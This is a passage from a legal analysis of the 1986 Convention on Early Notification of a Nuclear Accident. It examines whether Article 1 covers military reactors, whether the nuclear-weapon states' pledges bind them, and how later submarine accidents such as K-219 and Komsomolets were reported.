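The pledges apply only to accidents outside Article 1, so their importance depends on how much military activity Article 1 already covers. On the wide reading, it covers every reactor, fuel-cycle plant and waste facility, whoever runs it, and leaves out only the weapons and their testing. On the narrow reading, it covers these facilities only when they serve peaceful purposes. In 1986 the navies of the nuclear-weapon states ran several hundred reactors at sea, and their weapons programmes had other reactors and chemical plants on land. A government that keeps silent when a submarine's reactor catches fire near a neighbour's coast breaks the treaty on the wide reading but not on the narrow one.

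Lawyers settle such questions using the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which most states accept as customary law. They start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They can then use the drafting history to confirm that meaning, or to determine it if the words are ambiguous.

### The words of the list

The argument for the wide reading is short. A submarine's reactor is a nuclear reactor, and Article 1(2) covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located". Moser thought it did not matter whether a reactor's use was civil or military. His examples in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 44* (1989) included reactors for instruction and for "the recovery of certain radioactive materials". That phrase would fit a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs, although he did not mention one.

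Both sides can use the entry on radioisotopes, which the official text in the United Nations Treaty Series limits to farming, industry, medicine and research. A defender of the narrow reading would say that these purposes are all peaceful, and that the drafters had peaceful uses in mind throughout the list. But the drafters limited radioisotopes by purpose and put no such limit on reactors, fuel-cycle plants or waste facilities, so the better inference is that purpose does not matter for those.

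The preamble only weakly supports the narrow reading. It refers to cooperation in the "safe development and use of nuclear energy", which sounds like civil power, but the word "peaceful" does not appear, and propelling a submarine is a use of nuclear energy. Another paragraph of the preamble states that the purpose of early information is to minimise radiological consequences across borders, which applies equally to a naval reactor.

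The IAEA's mandate can also be used to support the narrow reading. Under its Statute, the agency promotes atomic energy for peace, health and prosperity, and must try to ensure that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Supporters of the narrow reading could argue that it would be odd for states to give such a body a role in naval accidents. But the convention requires the agency to pass on a warning, not to inspect or assist a navy. Britain saw no difficulty in this, since it promised to notify the IAEA of accidents to its military equipment.

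Accidents before 1986 also favour the wide reading. In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and released radioactive iodine, some of which reached continental Europe. In January 1978 Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that tracked ships for the navy, fell on northern Canada and scattered pieces of its reactor. The satellite that burned up in 1964 with about a kilogram of plutonium in its power source belonged to the US Navy. Under the narrow reading, notice would be voluntary if any of these accidents happened again, though Article 1 seems to describe exactly this kind of accident.

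Limiting the duty to civil plants would also require governments to distinguish them from military plants, even though engineers had not always built the two separately. Calder Hall, next to Windscale, sold electricity to the public grid and made plutonium for weapons in the same reactors. The N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, also did both. Article 1 contains no test for deciding whether such a plant counts as peaceful, so a government would have to invent one in the first hours of an emergency.

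The wording of Article 1 supports the wide reading less firmly for some fuel plants than for reactors. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel to recover uranium and plutonium, and is a standard part of the nuclear fuel cycle. If all its plutonium goes into warheads, a lawyer could argue that the plant no longer serves a fuel cycle. This argument is rather strained, because the plant does the same chemistry on the same kind of material as a civilian plant. Its tanks of liquid waste would in any case fall under "any radioactive waste management facility". The argument is much stronger for a factory that shapes plutonium into bomb parts, because it neither makes nor treats fuel. Such a factory probably falls outside Article 1 even on the wide reading, except for any part that manages waste.

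### What the experts said about military sites

The wide reading has strong support in the summary record of the experts' last meeting, on 15 August 1986, which the IAEA attached to the draft convention. The most important statement in it came from the American expert, whose government had resisted a broad scope more than almost any other. According to the record, he said there had been wide support in the working group for covering all reactors and fuel-cycle facilities, "irrespective of their location or of the use to which they were put". He later called the scope of Article 1 "broad and unprecedented".

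Four other experts were more explicit about military sites:

- Austria's said that the draft included all military nuclear facilities and activities except nuclear weapons and their tests.
- Switzerland's welcomed the first "multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities and activities".
- Australia's praised the two reluctant nuclear-weapon states for moving towards coverage of "both civil and military facilities and activities", and said that legal obligations covering both would be unique in a multilateral treaty.
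- India's complained that it was not enough to cover "peaceful or non-peaceful reactors and fuel cycle facilities" and leave out weapons.

India's statement is especially useful evidence because its expert was criticizing the draft. He had every reason to describe its scope as narrowly as he honestly could, yet he assumed that it covered military reactors. Austria's expert slightly overstated the point when he said that the draft included them "expressly", since the draft does not contain the word "military".

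The Dutch expert also interpreted Article 1 as covering an accident with a reactor in orbit, even though international law has no settled boundary between air space and outer space. A rule about orbiting reactors that excluded military satellites would have covered almost none, because nearly all the reactors flown by then were on Soviet military satellites such as Kosmos 954. The United States had launched only one, in 1965.

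In the record, no expert replied that the draft excluded military reactors. The American and Soviet experts were both present, and both spoke again after some of these statements or before the meeting closed. Silence in a meeting is not legal consent, and Australia's expert noted that countries could not give formal positions until their governments had studied the text. But the Soviet Union and the United States had argued for weeks over weapons, and it is hard to believe they would have let colleagues describe their submarines and plutonium plants as covered if they had disagreed.

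Two passages in the record suggest otherwise. The American expert's original instructions were to oppose any inclusion of "activities associated with nuclear weapons". In its ordinary sense, that phrase includes making plutonium for warheads, so a government could claim that the United States never agreed to cover production reactors or the reprocessing plants that served them. But the expert had just described support for covering reactors and fuel plants whatever their use, and he had objected specifically to including accidents with weapons and hazards from testing. His remarks are most consistent if the phrase meant handling and testing the weapons themselves. It does not exclude submarine reactors, because they propel a ship whether or not it carries nuclear missiles.

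In the other passage, the French expert says that states implicitly kept a right to withhold information for national security reasons. Such a right would limit how much a state must disclose about an accident, without removing any type of facility from the list. It may even slightly support the wide reading, because states would have less need of it if the convention covered only civil plants.

### Declarations by governments

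The wording of the British pledge suggests that the duty already covers some military facilities. In the February 1990 version, published in the IAEA's collection of declarations, Britain promised to notify accidents involving "military facilities or equipment which, although not of the type specified in Article 1", might have the consequences described there. If Britain needed to single out military facilities that are not of the listed type, other military facilities presumably are of that type, and the obvious candidates are naval reactors and the plants that serve them.

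The inference is reasonable, but the wording allows other readings. The phrase "although not of the type specified" could equally describe all military facilities, which would mean Britain thought none of them fell under Article 1. It could also describe the accident instead of the facility. When Peter Walker first gave the pledge in September 1986, he spoke of accidents at Britain's military installations in general and did not separate reactors from weapons. If the government thought its submarine reactors were already under a binding duty, one might expect it to have made that distinction. The British declaration is therefore weaker evidence than the statements made in August.

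India's declaration of January 1988 comes closest to a formal statement of the narrow reading. India complained that the convention "should have provided" for military facilities and vessels as well as weapons, which implies that the text left out at least some of those facilities and vessels. But the only specific legal gap India identified was the lack of a duty to report accidents with weapons and weapon tests, and its own expert had said in Vienna that the draft covered non-peaceful reactors. India may simply have been describing the complete treaty it wanted, including the parts it already had. Saudi Arabia's call for notice of all accidents, "civil or military", is ambiguous in the same way. Mauritius regretted only the omission of military activities "which involve nuclear weapons", which fits the wide reading.

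During the special session, Jordan's delegate had criticised the omission of military facilities without any such qualification, so at least one government seems to have thought the convention did not cover them. But he spoke as a critic of the convention, and the states that owned most of the facilities did not adopt his description.

The American ratification papers are also consistent with the wide reading. President Reagan (1987), in the message that sent the convention to the US Senate, said it required states to report accidents promptly and mentioned no limit to civil plants. When the United States ratified in September 1988, its only declaration on this convention was a refusal to accept arbitration or the International Court of Justice. The US Navy then had well over a hundred nuclear-powered ships and submarines. If American officials had believed that these were outside Article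 1 but that other countries disagreed, they could easily have said so in a short declaration. But they may have preferred not to raise the subject, so their silence is weaker evidence than the American expert's words in Vienna.

Many later summaries nevertheless describe the convention as a treaty about civil nuclear accidents. Some of them probably do so because states negotiated it soon after Chernobyl and at the IAEA, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Two descriptions by people close to the treaty contain no such limit. Flakus and Johnson, the latter then the IAEA's Legal Adviser, wrote in *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety* (1998) that it applies to "any accident involving facilities or activities of a State Party" that meets the conditions on release. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary refers to nuclear accidents in general. Neither description supports the narrow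 reading, though neither explicitly endorses the wide one, since they do not discuss submarines or weapons plants.

### Treaties that name the military exclusion

States that want to exclude military sites from a nuclear treaty usually do so explicitly. For example, the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, negotiated at the IAEA, requires states to guard nuclear material "used for peaceful purposes" against theft. Many of the governments that drafted the Early Notification Convention in 1986 had taken part in that negotiation and could have used the same phrase.

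Drafters returned to express limits in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which commits its parties to basic safety standards for power stations. Its second article, as reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), defines the "nuclear installations" it covers as any "land-based civil nuclear power plant", together with fuel and waste facilities on the same site that are directly related to running it. This wording excludes ships, military plants and research reactors. The duty to notify accidents covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", with none of these limits.

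Under Article 3 of the 1997 Joint Convention, which sets safety standards for spent fuel and radioactive waste, the convention does not apply to material within military or defence programmes unless the state declares that it does or permanently transfers the material to an exclusively civilian programme. The preamble adds that states should manage the excluded material in line with the convention's objectives. The drafters would hardly have needed these clauses if everyone had understood "radioactive waste" in an IAEA treaty to mean civil waste.

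The drafting record of the 1986 convention shows that several experts assumed that it covered military facilities. This makes it unlikely that the later treaties merely wrote down what governments had always assumed, as a supporter of the narrow reading could argue. Governments could also sensibly keep military sites out of the two later treaties while accepting the emergency duty. Parties to the later treaties must meet safety standards all the time, write regular reports and answer other countries' questions at review meetings. A navy would find that far more intrusive than sending a warning after a serious accident.

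### The European rulings on JASON and HMS Tireless

The best legal support for the narrow reading comes from two cases in which the European Court of Justice held that the Euratom Treaty of 1957 does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy. That treaty, which created the European Atomic Energy Community, has no general clause excluding military activity, and neither does the 1986 convention.

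The ruling in case C-61/03, of 12 April 2005, concerned JASON, a small reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, which the Ministry of Defence had used for training. When Britain dismantled it, the European Commission complained that the government had not supplied data on its plan for disposing of the radioactive waste, as Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty requires. The Court dismissed the complaint. It found that the treaty's aims were essentially civil and commercial, and that applying its rules to military installations might compromise essential defence interests. Because the treaty had no exceptions by which states could protect those interests, the Court inferred that military activities were outside the treaty altogether.

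Case C-65/04 concerned HMS Tireless, a nuclear-powered submarine whose reactor began to leak cooling water in May 2000 while the submarine was in the Mediterranean. The crew shut down the reactor and the submarine went to Gibraltar, a British territory beside Spain, where repairs lasted almost a year despite protests on both sides of the border. The Commission argued that Britain had failed to give the local population information required by a 1989 directive on radiological emergencies. On 9 March 2006 the Court dismissed this case too. The directive was based on the Euratom Treaty, so it could not apply to a military reactor either.

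These rulings show that a court may read a military exception into a nuclear treaty that does not mention one, so the wording of a list may matter little. In December 1987 the Community adopted its own rules under the Euratom Treaty on early notice of radiological emergencies, and their list also begins with any nuclear reactor, wherever located. On the Court's reasoning, those rules do not cover a submarine, even if the same phrase in the IAEA convention does.

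But the Court's reasoning does not fit the convention well. The Euratom Treaty lets European institutions demand plans in advance, set standards and inspect, so applying it to a naval base could reveal a great deal. The convention applies only when an accident may endanger another country. It also contains some of the protection for secrets that the Court could not find in the Euratom Treaty. For example, a state gives the exact location only "where appropriate" and may provide further information in confidence. The Court was not interpreting the convention, so it had no record before it of negotiators describing military reactors as covered. Britain and France are parties to the convention in their own right, and a limit on Euratom's powers does not reduce what they promised to other states.

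The Tireless leak would probably not have triggered the duty under either reading. The British government said it endangered neither the crew nor the public, and a leak that stays inside a submarine does not meet the conditions on release. If the fault had threatened to send radioactivity into Spain, the two readings would have led to different results.

### Six military accidents under each reading

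The table assumes that each accident causes a release that may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety.

| Source of the release | Wide reading | Narrow reading | Main difficulty for the wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submarine's reactor | Mandatory | Voluntary | None in the list, but the border condition is uncertain if the submarine is in a foreign port |
| A reactor that makes plutonium for weapons | Mandatory | Voluntary | The American objection to "activities associated with nuclear weapons" |
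| A reprocessing plant at a weapons site | Mandatory | Voluntary | Whether a plant that serves only weapons belongs to a "fuel cycle" |
| A reactor on a military satellite | Mandatory | Voluntary | Whether a fall from orbit crosses an international border |
| A crashed warhead | Voluntary | Voluntary | Does not arise |
| A weapon test that vents | Voluntary | Voluntary | Does not arise |

On the wide reading, a state must give notice if a fire damages a missile submarine's reactor. If the fire reaches only a warhead, notice is voluntary on either reading, even if the plutonium drifts ashore in the same country that a reactor leak would have reached. A government that accepted the wide reading would therefore have to know which part of the submarine was leaking before it knew whether the law required a warning.

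A release from the satellite, or from a submarine in a foreign port, may not meet the border condition, because it may start inside the country it harms. Australia's expert observed that the drafters had no common understanding of "transboundary" and had left its meaning to future practice, and he urged states to interpret it generously. The Dutch expert said that a release might affect another state without crossing a border in the strict legal sense. A court that took the convention's purpose seriously would probably agree with them, but it could also hold that the words require an actual crossing.

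The wide reading is clearly stronger. The ordinary meaning of the list, the drafting record and the contrast with treaties that explicitly exclude military facilities all support it. The case is strongest for naval reactors, where a court would very probably find a duty to notify. It is nearly as strong for plutonium production reactors and somewhat weaker for reprocessing plants that serve only a weapons programme.

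No international court has ruled on the question, and one may never do so, since most of the nuclear-armed parties have refused the convention's procedures for settling disputes. How governments apply the convention could also change the answer. If its parties consistently treated reporting naval reactor accidents as voluntary, and others accepted this, an interpreter would have to take that practice into account. A single notice would settle little, because a government can warn its neighbours about a submarine accident without saying whether it considers the warning required by Article 1 or voluntary under Article 3.

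## Whether the 1986 pledges bind the states that made them

Article 1 does not cover an accident with a nuclear weapon, even on its broadest reading, so a country next to a foreign weapons store has to rely on the pledges the five nuclear-weapon states made in September 1986. A public statement can legally bind a government without a treaty, but most ministers' speeches do not. Under the tests international lawyers use, none of the five pledges clearly binds the state that made it, though Britain's comes closest. Even without a binding pledge, a state that knows its accident is endangering a neighbour probably has to warn that neighbour under a more general rule.

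### How a public statement can bind a state

In the leading case, Australia and New Zealand sued France in May 1973 to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but between June and October 1974 its president and ministers announced several times that it would move its tests underground after that summer's series. In New Zealand's case, the International Court of Justice (1974) treated these statements as a whole and held that they bound France. By nine votes to six, the judges found that New Zealand's claim no longer had any object.

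Under the International Court of Justice's rule, a public statement binds the state that makes it if that state intends to be bound. The statement can be oral or written, and other states need not accept it, reply to it or offer anything in return. The Court based the rule on good faith, which entitles other governments to trust such a statement and to insist that the state keep its word. But it also said that any statement by which a state limits its own freedom should be interpreted narrowly. The Court repeated the rule in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974).

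The Court inferred from fairly thin evidence that France intended to be bound. France had never accepted that the law required it to stop testing, and none of its statements mentioned a legal obligation. A French note of 10 June said that the tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". New Zealand regarded that phrase as an escape clause, and as late as November its prime minister denied that France had given any assurance. The Court disagreed because the French president and defence minister had since dropped the qualification.

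A chamber of the International Court of Justice was more cautious in *Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)*, decided on 22 December 1986, three months after the pledges. Mali's president had told a journalist in 1975 that his government would comply with an African mediation commission even if it drew the frontier through Mali's capital. The chamber held that this remark did not bind Mali. Mali and Burkina Faso could simply have signed an agreement, whereas France could hardly have negotiated one with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its claim that its nuclear tests were lawful, so a unilateral statement was a natural way for it to commit itself. The chamber also called for particular caution when a statement is not addressed to a specific state.

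The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body that codifies international law, drew on these cases for ten Guiding Principles. The principles are not a treaty, but they list what a court would look for: a speaker with authority, a public statement, an intention to be bound and clear terms. A court would also consider how other states reacted.

### Authority and publicity

Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office. None of the five speakers held one of those posts. Other ministers may bind a state within their own field if their government has authorised them. Four of the speakers were ministers for energy, industry or the nuclear industry, and the fifth, Boris Shcherbina, was a Soviet deputy prime minister.

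An energy minister can clearly make promises about power stations, but it is less clear that one can make them about the air force's nuclear bombs. John Herrington had a better claim than most, since his Department of Energy designed and built America's warheads. He also read out a message from President Reagan, who could undoubtedly have bound the United States, but the IAEA's record places the pledge in Herrington's own speech, not in the message. In Britain, Peter Walker had no responsibility for military installations. The British declarations at signature and ratification largely solve that problem, as do the later Chinese note and Soviet government statement for those two countries.

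A court would probably accept that all five speakers had authority to bind their states. They spoke for their governments at a conference on this subject, and their governments' experts had made similar promises in August. It is even easier to show that the pledges were public, because the five spoke in open session before dozens of delegations and the IAEA published the record.

### Intention to be bound

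The table shows the words and acts that bear on intention.

| State | Evidence of a commitment | Evidence of a choice |
|---|---|---|
| China | "will notify", in the note of November 1986 | "on a voluntary basis", in both the speech and the note |
| France | "would provide information on all nuclear accidents" | "planned to provide"; "the option provided in Article 3" |
| Soviet Union | Government statement on the need to notify all accidents | "prepared to notify" |
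| United Kingdom | Formal declaration at signature, repeated at ratification | "intended to inform"; "would in practice notify" |
| United States | "would" provide notification | "voluntarily" |

A state can bind itself by a promise it makes freely, so the word "voluntary" does not settle the matter alone. But China and the United States applied the word to the notice itself, and a notice that the law requires is not voluntary. Herrington's speech supports this reading, because he also said that the United States would "voluntarily" notify accidents under Article 1 until it ratified the convention, when it would have no treaty duty to do so.

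France distinguished most clearly between binding commitments and voluntary notice. According to the IAEA's record of his speech, Alain Madelin separated the commitments France would take on by joining the convention from the information it planned to give under the option in Article 3. Shcherbina did not call notice voluntary, but he mentioned the Soviet Union's readiness to notify only in passing, in a sentence proposing a new warning system.

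In the records of the speeches, "would" may only be indirect speech for "will", but Britain's declaration is the government's own text. "Would in practice notify" sounds like a forecast of what British officials would do, and "in practice" suggests a contrast with what the law required. Britain also declared on the day it signed that it "will apply" the convention provisionally, so its lawyers chose firmer language when they wanted it. A supporter of the pledge could reply that "in practice" makes the pledge stronger, because it promises conduct and not just intentions. The French statements of 1974 also described conduct, and the Court still found that they created an obligation.

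The circumstances of 1986 were less favourable to finding a binding pledge than those of 1974. The five states were about to sign a treaty that uses "shall" in Article 2 and "may" in Article 3, and they could have accepted a duty to report weapon accidents in the normal way, by including it in that treaty. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had similarly agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. A court following *Frontier Dispute* would ask why governments that knew how to make binding promises about weapons had not made one here.

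This objection is strongest against the United States and the Soviet Union, which by Iran's account were the two states that opposed a wider duty. France and China had supported one, so the weak wording of Article 3 does not show that they were unwilling to be bound. Still, they could have declared that they "undertook" to notify, but chose more cautious words.

The best argument that the pledges are binding is that they were part of a bargain. Other governments gave up their demand for a wider duty in return, so it would be unfair for the five states to keep that benefit and treat their promises as not binding. But those governments knew the arrangement was voluntary, because they had complained about that.

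In April 1995 the same five states gave similar assurances about not using nuclear weapons against countries without them. Many of those countries doubted that the assurances were binding, and the International Law Commission remarked that the content of the statements justified their scepticism.

### Clear terms

A unilateral declaration creates an obligation only if its terms are clear and specific, and a court resolves any doubt in favour of the state that made it. Britain's declaration best meets this test because it alone specifies who will receive a notice. A court would find the least to enforce in France's pledge because of its conditions about "appropriate" information and national security.

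None of the five set a deadline or listed what a notice would contain. In a 2006 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, the Court refused to treat a Rwandan minister's statement about withdrawing treaty reservations as binding, partly because it gave no precise timetable. The pledges concern emergencies, so a court could reasonably infer that notice must come in time to be useful. But if a court read the pledges restrictively, a short call to one affected government might satisfy them.

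The Court reads even a binding promise narrowly. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its old case. The Court refused, because France's 1974 promise had covered only tests in the atmosphere.

### Countries that joined in reliance on the pledges

India signed the convention on 29 September 1986, five days after the speeches. It said it did so in view of the "solemn assurance" by the five nuclear-weapon states that they "undertake to notify all accidents". It repeated the point when it ratified in January 1988, adding that its policy was to give public declarations of state policy "equal validity with other international commitments", according to the IAEA's collection of declarations.

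India described a firmer and wider commitment than the five had offered. None of them had used the word "undertake" in a pledge, and all had limited their promises to accidents with possible or likely effects across a border. India's policy on how it treats public declarations does not determine what the United States or China meant by theirs.

Egypt and Sri Lanka, which read the convention's scope in light of the pledges, described the five states' declarations more carefully, as expressing a "readiness" to notify "on a voluntary basis". Their statements are therefore weak evidence of a legal duty. Both also assumed that all five would notify the IAEA and the affected states, although only Britain had said it would do so for accidents outside Article 1.

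Reliance of this kind cannot change what a pledge means. In *Nuclear Tests* the Court said it had to interpret a declaration itself and could not be bound by another state's reading of it. That rule helped New Zealand, because the Court found the French promise firmer than New Zealand had thought, but it would work against India, which took the pledges to be firmer than their wording suggests.

The reactions of other states still count as evidence. The IAEA's collection includes Israel's objections to Iraqi and Saudi declarations about recognising Israel, but no objections by the five nuclear-weapon states to what India, Egypt or Sri Lanka had said about the five's pledges. A lawyer for India could argue that a government that reads "undertake to notify all accidents" and stays silent has accepted the description. This argument is reasonable but not strong, because governments rarely correct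 each other's ratification statements and the five had no obvious reason to object to praise.

India could also try estoppel, the principle that a state may not go back on a position if another state has relied on it and suffered as a result. India would have to show some harm, but joining looks more like a benefit than a loss. Although India accepted a duty to report accidents at its own reactors, it gained the right to warnings from every other party, and its weapons remained outside the duty.

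Reliance would matter more if one of the five tried to withdraw a pledge that did bind it. Under the Guiding Principles, a state may not revoke such a declaration arbitrarily. A court would consider any terms on withdrawal, how far others had relied on the promise, and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed. The pledges contain no terms on withdrawal, so India's statement would be useful evidence that at least one country had joined the convention because of them.

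### Who could take a broken pledge to court

All the nuclear-weapon states except Britain opted out of the convention's binding dispute procedures when they signed it, two days after giving their pledges. The Soviet opt-out required the consent of every party to a dispute before it could go to arbitration or the Court. The opt-outs mean only that a neighbour could not use the convention to force any of these four states before a judge. They do not show that the pledges were empty, because they apply equally to Article 2, which undoubtedly binds all four.

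Of the three countries that relied on Britain's pledge, only Sri Lanka could sue Britain under the convention. India and Egypt opted out of the convention's dispute procedures in the same documents in which they relied on the pledges, and under Article 11(3), a state that opts out cannot use those procedures against others. Sri Lanka would still have to persuade the judges that a broken promise about an accident outside Article 1 is a dispute about the convention.

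A claimant might instead rely on Britain's general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. But in 2017 Britain excluded disputes connected with nuclear weapons from that acceptance, unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent to jurisdiction and take part in the case. A court is therefore very unlikely to rule on any of the five pledges.

### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

The four other nuclear-armed states made no such pledge when they signed or joined the convention. North Korea promised to apply the convention provisionally, but that promise covers only what the convention itself requires. India called for a general duty to notify, but that call did not commit it to act as if such a duty already existed.

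However, India and Pakistan have made binding promises to each other. In a memorandum signed at Lahore in February 1999, the year after both tested weapons, they agreed to notify each other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could create a risk of fallout or nuclear war. They turned this into an agreement on nuclear weapon accidents in February 2007. Each must immediately notify the other of an accident with its weapons that could create a risk of radioactive fallout harmful to both countries, or a risk of war between them. The agreement ran for five years, and they extended it in 2012 and 2017.

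India and Pakistan, which had fought a war as recently as 1999, agreed to a clearer duty to warn of accidents than any of the five pledges contains, but they owe it only to each other. If plutonium from an Indian warhead drifted into Bangladesh or Nepal, the agreement would not entitle either country to a warning.

Israel has made no comparable pledge, and making one would come close to admitting that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea openly tests and displays its weapons, so it does not have that reason for silence.

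### A general duty to warn

All nine states may have a duty to warn under customary law, including the four that made no pledge. Australia argued in a 1986 speech that such a duty already existed, and it drew attention to that part of the speech when it signed the convention.

The oldest important authority is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that Albania should therefore have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. No treaty in force between the two countries required this. The Court relied instead on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow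 its territory to be used against the rights of others.

*Corfu Channel* applies quite well to a fire in a weapons store. The danger in that case was military and the government had kept quiet about it, yet the Court made no exception for defence secrets. If a government knows that plutonium is drifting towards a town across the border, it is hard to see why its duty to warn, on grounds of humanity, should be weaker than Albania's. The case is less helpful when a government does not yet know whether anything has leaked. It also applies less well to a bomber crash abroad, because the accident happens on another state's territory, though the bomber's owner may be the only state that knows what was on board.

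Later texts state the duty more directly. Principle 18 of the 1992 Rio Declaration calls on states to notify other states immediately of emergencies likely to have sudden harmful effects on those states' environment. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Under Article 17, the state where an emergency arises must notify any state likely to be affected "without delay" and give it all relevant and available information. The articles apply to lawful activities that risk significant cross-border harm, and they contain no general exclusion for the armed forces. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security, but the state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can.

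The 2001 articles are not a treaty, and Article 17 binds states only so far as it reflects customary law. The underlying principle has good support, since the Court's 1996 opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons confirmed that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. A duty to warn follows fairly naturally, because a state that doesn't tell its neighbours about a plutonium release, when a telephone call could have sent them indoors, has not taken even the simplest precaution.

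The evidence from 1986 is mixed. Herrington said the special session would have been unnecessary if one country, by which he meant the Soviet Union, had not failed to meet its "international responsibilities". Madelin spoke of an "undeniable duty to provide information". Both were talking about a time before the convention existed, so they may have meant a general legal duty, but they may equally have meant a political or moral one. Spain's delegate denied that any obligation to notify had existed.

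The better view is that customary law requires a state to warn its neighbour when it knows that an accident threatens serious harm there, whether the source is a reactor or a warhead. A defender of the exception could argue that Article 3 replaced any customary duty with a choice, but "may notify" gives permission only under the convention and does not release a state from its duties under other rules. Article 3 also covers many accidents that endanger nobody abroad, for which a choice makes sense.

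This duty is narrower than the one in Article 2. It probably does not apply to minor releases, and it does not require a state to inform the IAEA. As with Article 2, few courts can hear claims under it. But it could support a claim for damages if a government stays silent and people suffer harm that a warning would have prevented. In December 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, a debt Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

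## Whether accidents at military sites have been reported since 1986

Whatever their legal force, the 1986 pledges can be judged by what the five states did after later accidents. The Soviet Union promptly told the IAEA about a submarine fire in 1986, but took most of a day to report another in 1989. Russia was slower to disclose the accident on the submarine Kursk in 2000, and it explained the 2019 explosion at Nyonoksa to the IAEA only when the agency asked. But hardly any known military accident since 1986 has endangered people in another country, so states that stayed silent usually did not break their pledges.

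Neither a press release nor a call to one neighbour counts as notice under Article 2, though a call to the threatened neighbour would probably satisfy every pledge except Britain's.

### The submarine K-219

On 3 October 1986, nine days after the Soviet pledge, leaking missile fuel exploded in a launch tube of the Soviet submarine K-219 in the Atlantic. The submarine carried 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. The explosion damaged the control equipment, so the crew had to shut down the reactors by hand. On 6 October, after a tow line broke, the submarine sank in about 5.5 kilometres of water.

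The Archive reports that the Soviet government informed the United States on the day of the explosion. Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, recorded the news from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, under 4 October, so it may have arrived a day later. He added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The message reached him two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS reported the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, told the United Nations in November that the Soviet Union had also "immediately notified" the agency "in the spirit of the Convention", according to the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fifth Meeting* (1986).

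Blix could speak only of the convention's spirit, because it did not enter into force until three weeks after the submarine sank. Even if it had been in force, it would probably not have required a notice, since the reactors were off and the wreck lay far out in the ocean. The Soviet pledge probably did not require one either, because it covered accidents that create a danger of a release across a border, so Moscow seems to have done more than it had promised.

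Its reasons had little to do with the promise. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling body, discussed the loss at length on 6 October, and according to the minutes nobody mentioned the convention or the promise (Politburo of the CC CPSU, 1986). Gorbachev pointed out that Reagan had thanked them for the earlier message, and proposed informing the Americans, the IAEA and TASS again. He was due to meet Reagan at Reykjavik five days later, and the Archive's editors think the summit influenced both sides.

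The minutes also record how the leaders decided what to tell other countries. The navy's commander, Vladimir Chernavin, reported that plutonium from the warheads would disperse and sink, and that corrosion would slowly spread radioactivity near the seabed but not to the surface. Gorbachev first suggested telling other governments that experts thought contamination was possible at great depth. Andrei Gromyko, the head of state, wanted to add that it would not be dangerous. Gorbachev then proposed saying, more vaguely, that experts were studying the consequences. By the end of the meeting, he wanted the message to state that there was no threat of contamination.

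He also wanted it to mention further Soviet measures at the site, to discourage the Americans from raising the wreck. The notice was quick, but the leaders planned to make it more reassuring than the navy's report. American forces had been watching the evacuation and already knew that a submarine was in trouble, but they depended on Moscow for information about the state of the reactors and warheads.

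### Submarine accidents near Norway

Norway has had more experience with Soviet and Russian notices than any other country because the Northern Fleet's main bases are close to its border. On 7 April 1989, fire broke out on the submarine Komsomolets, which sank about six hours later in the Norwegian Sea, southwest of Bear Island. Forty-two of the 69 crew died. According to the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (DSA, 2024), the wreck lies 1,680 metres down with one reactor and, reportedly, two nuclear torpedoes.

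By then the Soviet Union was a party to the convention, and it told the IAEA about the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the agency said that the notice arrived early on 8 April and assured it that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or contamination. Gorbachev also wrote to the leaders of Norway, Britain and the United States. The Washington Post reported that his message reached the Norwegian prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, about 18 hours after the fire began and more than an hour after the British government had received a similar one. The Harvard Crimson reported that Norway received official word nearly nine hours after the submarine sank, which would be about 15 hours after the fire began. American officials were already discussing the fire and the submarine's probable loss while they sought confirmation.

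Article 2 probably did not apply, because the crew had shut down the reactor early in the fire and a dangerous release to Norway was never likely. If it did apply, a delay of 15 to 18 hours is hard to reconcile with its requirement to notify "forthwith". As voluntary notice, the Soviet response was fairly good, because it reached the IAEA, the nearest state and two others within a day. Norwegian officials were annoyed about the delay but called the loss a tragic accident at sea, not a diplomatic incident.

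The wreck has since leaked a little, and the contamination has stayed close to it. *The Kursk Accident* (Amundsen, Lind and colleagues, 2001) describes minor releases through a ventilation tube of the reactor compartment. The reactor held about 3,100 trillion becquerels of caesium-137 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the warheads held about 16 trillion becquerels of plutonium. A joint Norwegian and Russian expedition measured another small leak in 2019 (Associated Press, *Small leak found from nuclear Soviet sub that sank in 1989*, 2019).

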